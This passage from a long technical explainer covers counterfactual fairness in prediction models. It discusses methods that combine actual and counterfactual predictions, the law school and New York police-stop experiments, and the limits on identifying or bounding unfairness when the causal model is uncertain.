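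Kim and colleagues argued that making U fully independent of A removes too much, for the same reason as in the year-of-birth example. They divided the latent variable into two parts. One part is independent of A and, together with A, produces the features that A affects. The other part may be correlated with A and produces the remaining features. When the model generates a counterfactual, it changes only the features that A affects. The user does not have to draw a complete causal graph, but still has to sort the features into these two groups. If the user puts a descendant of A among the features that A does not affect, the counterfactual will leave it unchanged and the predictor can pass on its bias.

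### Combining actual and counterfactual predictions

Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, instead start with the counterfactual features themselves. They calculate each person's features in every group and combine them in a way that does not depend on which version is real. The earlier applicant would score 5 in group 1 and 3 in group 0, so her average is 4 whichever group she belongs to. The predictor receives this average along with U. Zuo and colleagues prove that any predictor with these inputs is counterfactually fair if the causal model is known. If X is an exact function of A and U, the average adds no information beyond U, but it may make the relationship with Y easier to learn.

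Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, average the predictions instead. They start with the most accurate predictor φ, which may use both X and A and may be unfair. For an applicant with features x in group a, whose features in the other group would be x′, the fair prediction is

φ_CF(x, a) = P(A = a) φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) φ(x′, a′).

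They prove that no counterfactually fair predictor has a lower expected loss, measured by squared error for numbers or cross-entropy for classes. The proof assumes that U is independent of A and that X and A together determine U exactly.

The reason is easiest to see for squared error. A fair predictor must give the applicant and her counterfactual the same number, so under these assumptions its output can depend only on U. The best prediction from U alone is the average outcome of people with that U. Since A is independent of U, a share P(A = a) of those people belong to group a, so their average outcome is the weighted sum above.

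In the earlier university example, where Y = U + A and A is 1 or −1, a student with U = 0.5 gets an unfair prediction of 1.5 or −0.5. If the groups are the same size, the fair prediction is 0.5 in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy this costs. If p is the share of people in one of the groups, the mean squared error rises by

p(1 − p) E_U[(E[Y | U, A = a] − E[Y | U, A = a′])²].

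In the university example, the two expected outcomes always differ by 2, so with equal groups the expected squared error increases by 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1. In the red car example, race has no effect on accidents once aggressiveness is fixed, so fairness does not increase the error. For classification with cross-entropy loss, the increase in expected loss is I(A; Y | U), the information that A adds about Y when U is already known.

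The increase in error need not fall equally on the two groups. Suppose that 90% of the university's students belong to the gender with A = 1. The increase is now only 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.36. But a student with U = 0.5 gets the prediction 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1.3, which is 0.2 too low for a student in the majority and 1.8 too high for one in the minority.

With unlimited data and a squared-error loss, FairLearning would produce the same predictor under these assumptions, because it also fits the best function of U. But Zhou and colleagues found that their method had a lower error in simulations where every method had the true U and counterfactuals. The advantage must come from how well each method learns from limited data. Developers can also apply their method to an existing predictor without retraining it.

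In practice the counterfactual features are estimates. Zhou and colleagues show that if these estimates are off by at most ε, and the predictor's output changes by at most L when its input changes by one unit, then the average gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions is at most Lε. For example, if predicted grades rise by 0.1 for each exam point and the estimated scores are off by at most 2 points, the average gap is at most 0.2. But ε is usually unknown. To test their method on law students, Zhou and colleagues had to train a model on the real records and use it to simulate students with known counterfactuals. On these simulated students, a version of their method that also trained on estimated counterfactuals was more accurate and fairer than either a predictor based on U alone or the method of Zuo and colleagues.

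Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, apply a similar idea to predictions that give a set of possible outcomes. Conformal prediction scores how badly each possible outcome fits the record and keeps those whose scores don't exceed a cutoff. It sets the cutoff from past cases so that the set contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Guldogan and colleagues calculate each score for the person's actual and counterfactual features and combine the results, for example by averaging, so that the person's set is the same in every group. Their proof relies on the same two assumptions as Zhou and colleagues' theorem.

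### Repeated decisions without additive noise

Some systems make a series of decisions about the same person. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take at each step, and its actions can affect the person's later features. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of PowerED, a 12-week study that aimed to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, a program used information such as a patient's reported pain to choose a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counsellor. The paper cites research finding that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. A program that relied on these reports could underestimate their pain and give them fewer calls from counsellors.

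In this setting, counterfactual fairness requires that, at every step, each action would have the same probability if the patient had belonged to another group, with the latent variables and past actions unchanged. An earlier algorithm achieved this by assuming additive noise, as at level 3. Zhang and colleagues instead match ranks. Given a patient's history, if their value is at the 90th percentile for their own group, the method assigns them the value at the 90th percentile for the other group.

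Matching ranks finds the right counterfactual for X = 2A + (1 + A)U, where the residuals gave the wrong one, because the applicant's scores of 3 in group 0 and 8 in group 1 have the same rank within their groups. The method goes through the weeks in order, because each week's values depend on the previous week's. It then gives the learning program the patient's values in every group, along with a reward averaged over the groups. If the estimates are correct, these data don't depend on the patient's actual group, so any policy the program learns from them is fair.

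The remaining assumption is that each feature and reward strictly increases with a single numerical latent variable. This is weaker than assuming additive noise, but it still means that people with the same history would keep their order if they all changed group. Suppose pain scores depended only on the severity of an injury in one group, and also on willingness to report pain in the other. Changing group could then reorder the patients, and matching their ranks would give the wrong counterfactuals.

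### Training on invented causal models

All these methods require the user to supply some causal knowledge about the data. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this requirement with *FairPFN*, a neural network trained on about 1.5 million invented causal models. For each model, they generated a dataset in which a protected attribute affected the features and the outcome. They then removed the arrows out of the protected attribute and generated the outcomes again. FairPFN learned to predict these fair outcomes from the biased data. To apply it to a new dataset, the user only has to identify the protected attribute's column.

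Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 simulated datasets. On 40% of them, no competing method matched it on both fairness and accuracy while beating it on one, even though some competitors had access to the true latent variables or counterfactuals. On the law school and Adult datasets, changing the protected attribute altered FairPFN's average prediction by less than 0.01. The largest change for any individual was below 0.05 in the law school data and below 0.2 in Adult. However, Robertson and colleagues had to assume causal graphs for both datasets to calculate these changes, so the results show fairness only relative to those graphs.

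FairPFN still depends on causal assumptions, which now lie in the choice of training examples. In theory, its predictions approximate an average over possible causal models φ:

p(y_fair | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y_fair | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ.

Here D is the new dataset, p(D | φ) measures how well a model fits it, and p(φ) is how often such models appeared in training. If two causal models fit the data equally well but imply different fair predictions, the one that appeared more often in training gets more weight.

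Training on causal data does not by itself produce fair predictions. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu and Khalil (2026) studied TabPFN, a related network that is also trained on data from invented causal models, but not with the aim of fair outcomes. They found that its improvements in fairness were moderate and inconsistent.

FairPFN also handles only one protected attribute with two values. When Robertson and colleagues used it to remove the effect of race from the law school predictions, the predictions became more strongly correlated with sex. FairPFN was trained only on models in which nothing else caused the protected attribute, which rules out unmeasured confounding between that attribute and the outcome. When Robertson and colleagues tested it on data that broke this assumption, it behaved like an ordinary classifier.

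## What did the experiments on law students and police stops find?

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on two real datasets, one of American law students and one of men the New York police had stopped. The law school experiment shows how much accuracy the fair predictors lose. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because no record can show how the same student would have done if they were of another race.

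### Two models of the same students

The law school data come from a survey by the Law School Admission Council at 163 US law schools in the 1990s. Kusner and colleagues used the records of 21,790 students. Each record contains the student's race, sex, undergraduate grade average (GPA), law school entrance exam score (LSAT) and first-year average (FYA), which is the outcome to predict. FYA is standardised, so one unit is roughly one standard deviation. *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning* (2023), which uses the same data, counts 18,285 White and 1,282 Black students, or about 84% and 6% of the total. The data exclude rejected applicants.

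Kusner and colleagues trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the other 20%. They compared their fair predictors with two baselines. *Full* uses GPA, LSAT score, race and sex, while *Unaware* uses only GPA and LSAT score.

The first fair predictor comes from the level 2 model, which has one latent variable, the student's knowledge, K:

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b_G + k_G K + r_G R + s_G S, σ_G)

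LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + k_L K + r_L R + s_L S))

FYA ~ Normal(k_F K + r_F R + s_F S, 1)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from". The two numbers in brackets after "Normal" are the mean and standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution. The Poisson distribution is a common choice for counts, and the exponential function, exp, keeps its mean above zero. R and S are race and sex, and the modeller estimates the remaining letters from the data. The first line contains the assumption that K is independent of race and sex.

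Kusner and colleagues inferred each student's K with Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, and trained a regression to predict the first-year average from K. They call this predictor *Fair K*.

The level 3 model has no knowledge variable. It gives each score its own error term:

GPA = b_G + r_G R + s_G S + ε_G

LSAT = b_L + r_L R + s_L S + ε_L

FYA = b_F + r_F R + s_F S + ε_F

The error terms must be independent of race and sex, but they may be correlated with one another. A student whose college GPA is above the average for her race and sex will often have an LSAT score above that group's average too. The second fair predictor, *Fair Add*, uses the residuals of the GPA and the LSAT score to predict the first-year average.

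In their 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues describe the predictors as logistic regressions. They probably meant linear regressions, because first-year averages are continuous and logistic regression is for yes-or-no outcomes.

### How much the fair predictors can still predict

Kusner and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual grades. It was 0.873 for Full, 0.894 for Unaware, 0.929 for Fair K and 0.918 for Fair Add. They describe the loss as "a small amount of accuracy", and the RMSEs of Fair K and Fair Add are only about 6% and 5% higher than Full's.

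Whether that is small depends on how accurate a prediction can be without any information about the applicants. A school could give every applicant the same prediction, which would be counterfactually fair but useless. The 2017 paper does not report the error of such a constant prediction, but *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) reports an error of 0.952 on nearly the same data. Its sample consists of 20,412 White, Black and Asian students, with 20% held out for testing, and race is the only protected attribute.

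The table compares these results with those of *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference*, an informal replication posted online. The Fair K figure in the last column is for a predictor based on the same level 2 model.

| Predictor | Kusner and colleagues | *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference* | *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.896 |
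| Unaware | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| Fair Add | 0.918 | 0.918 | – |
| Fair K | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.932 |
| Constant | – | – | 0.952 |

One way to compare the predictors is to ask what share of the constant prediction's squared error each of them removes:

1 − (RMSE / 0.952)².

In the 2023 sample, the share is 11% for Full, 9% for Unaware and 4% for Fair K. If the error of a constant prediction was about the same in the original experiment, the shares there were 16% for Full, 12% for Unaware, 7% for Fair Add and 5% for Fair K. Even Full predicts first-year grades poorly, and the fair predictors keep only about 30% to 45% of its advantage over a constant prediction, a much larger loss than is apparent from the raw errors.

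Some of the loss is intended, since race and sex help to predict grades and the fair predictors must not use that information. But Fair K also has a higher error than Fair Add. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the conference that published the paper, doubted that the Bayesian model was needed. The reviewer suggested subtracting the effects of race and sex from the scores and treating the first principal component of the residuals (the weighted combination that varies most) as the student's knowledge. Fair Add is simpler still, and it avoids inferring K, which took more than 45 hours of sampling in the replication.

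Modelling LSAT scores as a Poisson variable may partly explain Fair K's higher error. A Poisson variable's variance equals its mean. The average LSAT score in the data is about 37, so the model implies that students with the same knowledge, race and sex would still have scores with a standard deviation of about 6. About half of the scores would fall between 33 and 41 even if all the students were identical in these respects, and the middle half of the real scores lies in the same range. The model can therefore attribute very little of the variation in LSAT scores to knowledge, so a student's LSAT score adds little to its estimate of their knowledge.

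### Testing the baselines on simulated students

Kusner and colleagues also tested whether Full and Unaware were counterfactually fair. This required each student's scores under a different race or sex, so they assumed that the level 2 model was true. They estimated its parameters from the real records and used it to generate two sets of scores. One set kept the students' actual race and sex, and the other changed one of these attributes. They then plotted the distribution of predicted first-year averages for each set. If a predictor is fair, the two curves should coincide.

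For Full, the curves differed for every change of race that Kusner and colleagues tried. The curves for Unaware also differed, but by less. *When Worlds Collide*, a follow-up by the same four researchers, reports that the effect was largest between Black and White students. A change of sex made little difference to either predictor. Kusner and colleagues attribute this to the small estimated effects of sex on the scores. The weights were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women in the GPA equation, and 1.1 for both in the LSAT equation.

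Matching curves, like matching averages, do not prove that a predictor is fair to each individual. *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) calls this kind of comparison a population-level evaluation and argues that it may be inadequate under some conditions. The problem is probably minor here. In the level 2 model, a change of sex moves everyone's expected LSAT score in the same direction, and the same is true of expected GPA, so large effects on individuals are unlikely to cancel out.

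The dependence on the model is a more serious problem. Unaware predicts from the GPA and the LSAT score, so in any model where race affects those scores, changing a student's race will usually change the prediction. Kusner and colleagues had already assumed that race affects the scores. The simulation therefore mainly adds an estimate of the size of the change, which is only as good as the level 2 equations.

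The plots also leave out the two fair predictors. Any function of K would pass the test automatically, because the simulation holds K fixed when it changes a student's race. Fair Add would not pass exactly, because the exponential function in the LSAT equation makes race multiply the expected score instead of adding to it. If a change of race raises expected scores by 10%, a student expected to score 30 gains 3 points, and one expected to score 40 gains 4. Fair Add subtracts the same group average from both, so it cannot remove both effects. Fair Add is therefore slightly unfair if the level 2 model is true. Russell and colleagues later trained predictors to be approximately fair under both models at once.

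Kusner and colleagues anticipated the objection that a method will obviously do well on a model that obeys its own assumptions. They replied in their supplement that the criticism "is not warranted", because machine learning researchers typically test causal methods on simulations in which the assumptions hold. In their view, the main purpose of an experiment on a new concept is to find out how competing methods behave with limited data. They left robustness to wrong assumptions for later work.

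This is a reasonable defence of simulation in general, because a method that fails when its assumptions hold doesn't need to be tested when they don't. But it doesn't fit this experiment very well. A test of how the method behaves with limited data would vary the number of students and measure how unfair Fair K becomes when its parameters are only estimates. The published experiment uses one sample size and tests only the baselines for fairness.

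Another NIPS reviewer thought the conclusions would not be particularly robust if the strong causal assumptions were wrong, and asked for experiments that violated them. The reviewer gave two examples, causal effects that differ from person to person and errors in measuring the features, and considered both very likely in areas such as crime, housing and admissions.

*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* later reported a test of this kind on simulated data with a known causal model. It measured unfairness by the Wasserstein distance, or how far apart the distributions of predictions were for people in different counterfactual groups. A fair predictor should have a distance of zero. A predictor built with Kusner and colleagues' method had a distance of 3.07 with the correct causal model and 3.79 with a wrong one. The wrong model also gave a lower RMSE (1.30, compared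 with 1.34), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it.

### Later uses of the law school data

The law school records have since become a standard test for new methods, and later researchers have often reused the 2017 models along with them. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* treats the level 2 model as the "true causal model" of the students and scores every predictor against it. On this test, the paper's own method matched Unaware's error of 0.909 while reducing the distance between counterfactual predictions from 10.1 to 0.02. The method therefore achieves fairness with almost no loss of accuracy only if the level 2 model is right, and Kusner and colleagues had offered that model as a conjecture.

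Robertson and colleagues changed the model by adding an arrow from the GPA to the LSAT score and another from the LSAT score to the first-year average, because the results arrive in that order. In their version, race affects the first-year average both directly and through the earlier scores. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that any method for counterfactual fairness is difficult to validate because true counterfactuals are not available.

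Some papers use the data to compare definitions of fairness. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applied a different counterfactual criterion to a random predictor, Full, Unaware and a predictor that meets the 2017 definition. It concluded that the choice of criterion can affect which predictor a developer should use. *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning* uses a definition that needs no causal model, because it only requires the average prediction error to be similar for Black and White students.

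### Police stops in New York

The second experiment, in the 2017 supplement, uses records of police stops. Since 2002, New York police officers have recorded details of every stop, such as whether they frisked or searched the person, used force, found a weapon or made an arrest. Kusner and colleagues used the 38,609 stops of men in 2014, more than 90% of that year's stops.

Their model has one latent variable, which they call *criminality* and assume to be independent of race. In the model, criminality and race both affect whether the police frisk, search or arrest a man, whether they use force, and whether he is carrying a weapon. Kusner and colleagues wrote, "We do not claim that this model has a solid theoretical basis", and presented it as an illustration of how such an analysis could work.

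The police arrested 12.1% of the 4,492 White men they stopped and 19.8% of the 2,414 Black Hispanic men, the highest rate for any group in the data. To estimate how much of this difference was due to race, Kusner and colleagues used their model to calculate whether the police would have arrested each man if his race had been different but his criminality the same. The police made 5,659 arrests in total. Under the model, they would have made 3,722 if all the men had been White, 34% fewer, and 6,439 if all the men had been Black Hispanic, 14% more.

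These numbers depend heavily on what criminality measures. Four of the five facts used to infer it are police decisions, and the fifth, a weapon, is often found only because an officer decided to search. Kusner and colleagues define criminality cautiously, as an index of the other things about a person, independent of race, that the police have acted on, but the name suggests something about the person's own conduct. If two men of the same race behaved in the same way, but one met an officer who frisks and searches everybody, the model would infer that this man was more criminal. A predictor based on criminality would then count the officer's habits against him and still be counterfactually fair according to the model. The records also include only men whom the police chose to stop, and officers may have needed less reason to stop members of some groups.

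The reported totals are also hard to reconcile with the model. If criminality is independent of race and nothing else links race to arrests, White men are a representative sample in terms of criminality, so making everyone White should produce the arrest rate that White men actually had. That rate, 12.1% of 38,609 stops, gives about 4,670 arrests, roughly 950 more than the reported 3,722. The same calculation for Black Hispanic men gives about 7,640 arrests instead of 6,439. Either the fitted model does not reproduce the real arrest rates, or Kusner and colleagues lowered the totals when they converted probabilities into yes-or-no arrests. The effect has the same direction in both calculations, but its size is uncertain even under the model's own assumptions.

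## Can data show which causal model is right?

In both the law school and police experiments, Kusner and colleagues derived the counterfactuals from equations they had assumed. Data can rule out some equations, such as those that imply the wrong average score for a group. But many sets of equations will always be consistent with the data, and a predictor can be fair under some of them and unfair under others.

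### Two models of one coin

Let U be the result of a fair coin toss, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, unrelated to the protected attribute A. In the first model, the feature X is the result of the toss:

X = U.

In the second model, members of group 1 get the opposite of their toss:

X = U if A = 0

X = 1 − U if A = 1.

The table gives the value of X in each case.

| Toss (U) | First model, A = 0 | First model, A = 1 | Second model, A = 0 | Second model, A = 1 |
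|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column contains one 0 and one 1, so in both models half of each group has X = 1. No dataset of A and X can separate the models, however large it is. An experiment would not help either. If a researcher could assign people to groups at random, half of each group would still have X = 1, because in both models

P(X = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(X = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 1/2.

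The models differ only along the rows, which compare the same person in both groups, and nobody can observe a person in both.

Suppose the prediction is Ŷ = X, and a person has A = 1 and X = 1. Under the first model her U is 1, so in group 0 she would also have X = 1 and get the same prediction. Under the second model her U is 0, so in group 0 she would have X = 0 and get the opposite prediction. The same reasoning applies to every other record, so the predictor is fair to everyone in the first model and to no one in the second. Mixtures of the two models also fit the data. If 30% of people follow the second model and the rest follow the first, half of each group still has X = 1, but the predictor is unfair to that 30%. Any other percentage would fit equally well.

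The second model may look contrived, but it has a realistic counterpart. Suppose teachers reward assertiveness in boys and punish it in girls. The same trait then raises one group's marks and lowers the other's. With U symmetric around zero, and scores measured from the average of group 0, the two models might be

X = 2A + U

X = 2A + (1 − 2A)U.

In the second model, U is added to the score in group 0 and subtracted from it in group 1. An applicant from group 1 who scored 5 would have scored 3 in group 0 under the first model and −3 under the second. The residual X − 2A, which a level 3 predictor would use, is fair only under the first. The residuals also have the same spread in both groups, so the check that exposed a wrong additive-noise model earlier would not reveal an error here.

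Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2017 paper, calling structural equations "in general unfalsifiable" even if a researcher could experiment on every variable. They advise testing whatever a model implies about the data, treating the rest as conjecture, and holding the whole model as provisional in case someone later measures a variable that used to be hidden. In the coin example, measuring U directly would distinguish the models, since members of group 1 would have either X = U or X = 1 − U. Until then, researchers have to choose between the models on grounds other than the data.

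### How far data can limit the unfairness

The coin is an extreme case, in which the data allow any amount of unfairness. If the groups have different results, the data are more informative. Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 90% of group 1 pass an exam. There are four types of people: those who would pass in either group, those who would pass only in group 0, those who would pass only in group 1, and those who would fail in both. Assume that the two groups contain the same mix of types. Then

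share(both) + share(only 0) = 0.6

share(both) + share(only 1) = 0.9.

Since the four shares add up to 1, the share who would pass in both groups must be at least 0.5, and it cannot exceed 0.6. An applicant from group 1 who passed would therefore have had a 56% to 67% chance of passing in group 0 (0.5/0.9 to 0.6/0.9). If the school admits everyone who passes, it violates counterfactual fairness under every set of equations that fits these data, but the exact size of the violation remains unknown.

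Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, worked out when this happens for counterfactual fairness. They assume that the causal graph is known and that no hidden factor affects two variables at once, but they do not assume any particular equations. The counterfactual is not identified if the facts used to describe a person include a feature that A affects and that in turn affects the prediction. Otherwise, it is identified. For example, if sex affects an exam score and the score affects the prediction, an analyst can learn what would happen on average to women of a certain age had they been men, but not to women of that age with a certain score. The 2017 definition uses the whole record, so the counterfactuals it requires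 are nearly always unidentified.

For the unidentified cases, Wu and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds. Let w be the person's features that A does not affect, and let b stand for the features that it does. Nobody knows what b would have been in the other group, a′, so the bounds use the most and least favourable possibilities:

min_b P(Ŷ = 1 | a′, w, b) ≤ P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = 1 | record) ≤ max_b P(Ŷ = 1 | a′, w, b).

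The test for a complete record uses a tolerance τ, 0.05 by default, for the difference between a person's counterfactual and actual chances of a favourable decision. The decision counts as fair if both bounds on the difference lie within τ of zero, and unfair if the range between them lies entirely above τ or entirely below −τ. Otherwise, the data cannot determine whether it is fair.

They tested the bounds on 100,000 simulated people, whose true counterfactuals they could calculate. The table shows the results for the four possible profiles and the verdict for each under the rule.

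| Profile | Lower bound | True difference | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.399 | Unfair |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.467 | 0.471 | Unfair |
| 3 | −0.082 | −0.038 | 0.147 | Undetermined |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.374 | Unfair |

The true value always lies within the bounds, and in profiles 2 and 4 it is at or almost at one end. The decisions for profile 3 were fair within the tolerance, but an analyst with only the data could not have known this.

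Wu and colleagues also used the bounds to repair classifiers. Their method changes some decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to keep as much accuracy as possible while the worst case stays within τ. On the Adult census data, the repair lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression from 77.2% to 69.5%. A level 1 predictor, which uses only features that sex does not affect, reached 66.9%. The gain over level 1 is small because a guarantee that covers every possible set of equations nearly rules out using features that sex affects. Both the most and the least favourable values of b must give nearly the same result as the person's actual record, so b can have little effect on the decision. With τ = 0.05, the chance of a favourable decision can vary by at most 0.1 among people who differ only in features that sex affects.

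These bounds are wider than necessary because they ignore how often each value of b occurs. In the exam example they would run from 0% to 100%, although the pass rates narrow the range to 56% to 67%. *PC-Fairness* (2019) develops a general method based on response types like the four above, using constrained optimisation to search for the largest and smallest effects. The method also covers path-specific fairness and returns a single number whenever the effect is identified.

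In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use a Bayesian method that draws thousands of complete causal models fitting the data, calculates the unfairness in each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. They applied it to the COMPAS data, in which each defendant has a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, and counted scores above 5 as high. If a woman with at most two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge had been a man, her chance of a high score would have been 8 to 47 percentage points higher. For a woman with more than two prior offences and a felony charge, it would have been 2 to 41 points lower. The ranges for the other two combinations of charge and record included zero.

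These intervals are wide, but they may still be too narrow. A Bayesian analysis starts with a judgement about which models are more plausible, and data can correct that judgement only where the models predict different data. In the coin example, an analyst who initially considers every percentage of people following the second model equally likely will report a 95% interval from 2.5% to 97.5%, however many records they collect. Someone with a different starting judgement would report a different interval, and more data would not make the two intervals agree. Rho and colleagues note that users who want the worst case can take the smallest and largest sampled values instead.

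For race, Rho and colleagues estimated an effect of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score, but the causal graph contained no path of arrows from race to the score, so the analysis attributed the whole gap to hidden common causes, such as where people live. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS meets the 2017 definition with respect to race, although they argue that the gap should still count as unfair. The estimate has no uncertainty because it follows from the graph, which they obtained from a search algorithm and their own background knowledge. It is wrong if race affects a defendant's criminal record, for example because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely.

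### What it costs to assume a single answer

Stronger assumptions can narrow the bounds to a single value. A common one is that the equations are *monotone* in the latent variable, so a higher U never lowers X in either group. The first coin model satisfies this, but the second does not because a higher U gives a lower X in group 1. In the exam example, monotonicity implies that everyone who would pass in group 0 would also pass in group 1. The share who would pass in both groups is then exactly 0.6, and the successful applicant from group 1 would have had a 67% chance of passing in group 0.

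Zhang and colleagues relied on the assumption of monotonicity when they matched ranks in their work on repeated decisions. Additive noise is a stricter version of that assumption.

Monotonicity is plausible when U is something like knowledge, which should help everybody in an exam. It is much less plausible when U is assertiveness, because one group may be punished for what earns the other praise. An auditor might be looking for this form of discrimination, but assuming monotonicity rules it out. Since both versions of the exam equations produce the same scores, the auditor could not tell from the data that the assumption was wrong.

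Wu and colleagues measured how unfair predictions can be when a developer wrongly assumes additive noise. They trained a logistic regression on level 3 residuals from their simulated data. Its predictions were fair for two of the four profiles. For another, every member of the disadvantaged group received an unfavourable prediction but would have received a favourable one in the other group. This was a hard test for the method, because additive noise suits continuous quantities such as exam scores and all the features here had only two values. But developers do apply such models to yes-or-no features, and a developer without the true equations could not have observed the failure directly.

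### Fairness under several models at once

In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell and colleagues propose that if experts cannot agree on a model, a developer could try to satisfy all of them. Their example is a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, and a job leaves less time for study. One expert might think this explains all the racial differences in study time, while another might add a direct arrow from race to study. A third might accept the arrows but insist that study hours should count as the student's own choice.

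Exact fairness under every such model quickly becomes impossible for any useful predictor. In the coin example, write f(x, a) for the prediction given to a person with X = x and A = a. Fairness under the first model requires

f(0, 0) = f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) = f(1, 1).

Under the second model, a change of group also reverses X, so fairness requires

f(0, 0) = f(1, 1) and f(1, 0) = f(0, 1).

Together these make all four predictions equal, so two models were enough to leave only constant predictors. In general, each extra model gives every person another counterfactual record that must receive the same prediction. Adding models links more records in this way, until everybody must get the same prediction. Russell and colleagues point out that two models may again be enough when the latent variables are uncertain and follow bell-shaped distributions, because almost any record is then a possible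 counterfactual of any other.

They therefore allow small differences. If a model determines the counterfactual features exactly, a predictor is approximately fair when

|f(x_{A←a}, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε

for every person and every other group a′. Here x_{A←a′} stands for the features the person would have had in group a′. If the model leaves the counterfactual uncertain, the difference must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, a change of group may move a prediction by more than 0.1 in at most 5% of the counterfactuals that fit the person's record. In the coin example, this relaxation lets the four predictions differ by up to 2ε.

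To train such a predictor, Russell and colleagues add a penalty for unfairness to the usual loss. The penalty for person i under model j is

μ_j = max{0, |f(x_{A←a}, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| − ε},

so a difference of 0.25 costs 0.15 when ε is 0.1, and a difference of 0.08 costs nothing. For uncertain counterfactuals, they average this over many random draws. Training then minimises

(1/n) Σ_i loss(f(x_i, a_i), y_i) + λ Σ_j (1/n) Σ_i Σ_{a′} μ_j(f, x_i, a_i, a′).

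The number λ sets the weight of fairness against accuracy. Its final value is the smallest in a tested range that meets the fairness condition. For linear predictors with an ordinary loss, the problem is convex, so training can find the best solution. As with many of the autoencoder methods, the finished predictor needs only a person's ordinary features.

A simpler approach is to build a fair predictor for each causal model and average them, giving more weight to the more probable models. Russell and colleagues reject this because the average could be clearly unfair under every model. A company may also have to show a regulator that the worst case is acceptable, and it cannot do that with an average.

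They tested the method on Black and White law students, using the two models from the 2017 paper, and on COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. For COMPAS, they assumed two latent factors, juvenile and adult criminality, and compared models with and without certain additional arrows. In both experiments, they required the fairness condition to hold for 95% of people under both models. For the law students, prediction error rose as ε decreased. For the defendants, both a linear classifier and a neural network were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction even at a small δ, and they approached the accuracy of an unfair classifier as ε grew.

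These results show that useful predictors exist when the models are similar. The two COMPAS models share the same latent factors and most of their arrows, and both law school models assume that the latent variables are independent of race. If the candidate models had differed as sharply as the two coin models do, any predictor with a small ε would have been almost constant. The method also enforces fairness only under the models that its users include.

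### Letting an algorithm propose the graphs

Drawing up candidates by hand is difficult, since ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10^18 different causal graphs. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, have an algorithm propose them. They draw random samples from the training data, with replacement, and run a causal discovery program on each. The program looks for graphs that explain which variables are related and which are not. Often several graphs do this equally well. For example,

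A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C

all imply that A and C are unrelated among people with the same B. The method keeps every graph in such a set. The user can also impose restrictions, for instance that nothing in a criminal record can cause a person's race.

To measure how much the graphs disagree, Valério and colleagues calculate how often each arrow appears. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is

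−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

They average this over all arrows and scale it so that 0 means complete agreement and 1 means each arrow appears in half of the graphs.

They then fit linear equations to each graph, calculate every test person's counterfactual features, and pass these to the classifier under audit. The *positive switch rate* is the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if they belonged to the other group. The *negative switch rate* is the share of people with a positive prediction who would get a negative one. Each graph produces its own rates, so the audit can report an average and a 95% interval across graphs.

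In a simulation with a protected attribute, A, and two features, X₁ and X₂, the user's restrictions on the causal graph affected the results more than anything else. With no restrictions, the positive switch rate for a logistic regression averaged 21% (interval 0% to 60%). It was 58% (50% to 67%) when the user specified that A comes before both features, and 0.4% (0% to 7%) when the user instead ruled out an arrow from A to X₁. The last two intervals are fairly narrow and do not overlap, so at least one of them is badly wrong. A narrow interval means only that the graphs satisfying a restriction give similar rates, and the restriction itself may be false.

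Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers on the COMPAS data to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, without using race as an input. They specified that race, age and sex come before the criminal record and do not cause one another, which left 352 causal graphs. The table shows the share of predictions that would change if the defendant's race were different.

| Classifier | White defendants predicted not to reoffend who would switch | Black defendants predicted to reoffend who would switch |
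|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% | 28.2% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 39.1% |

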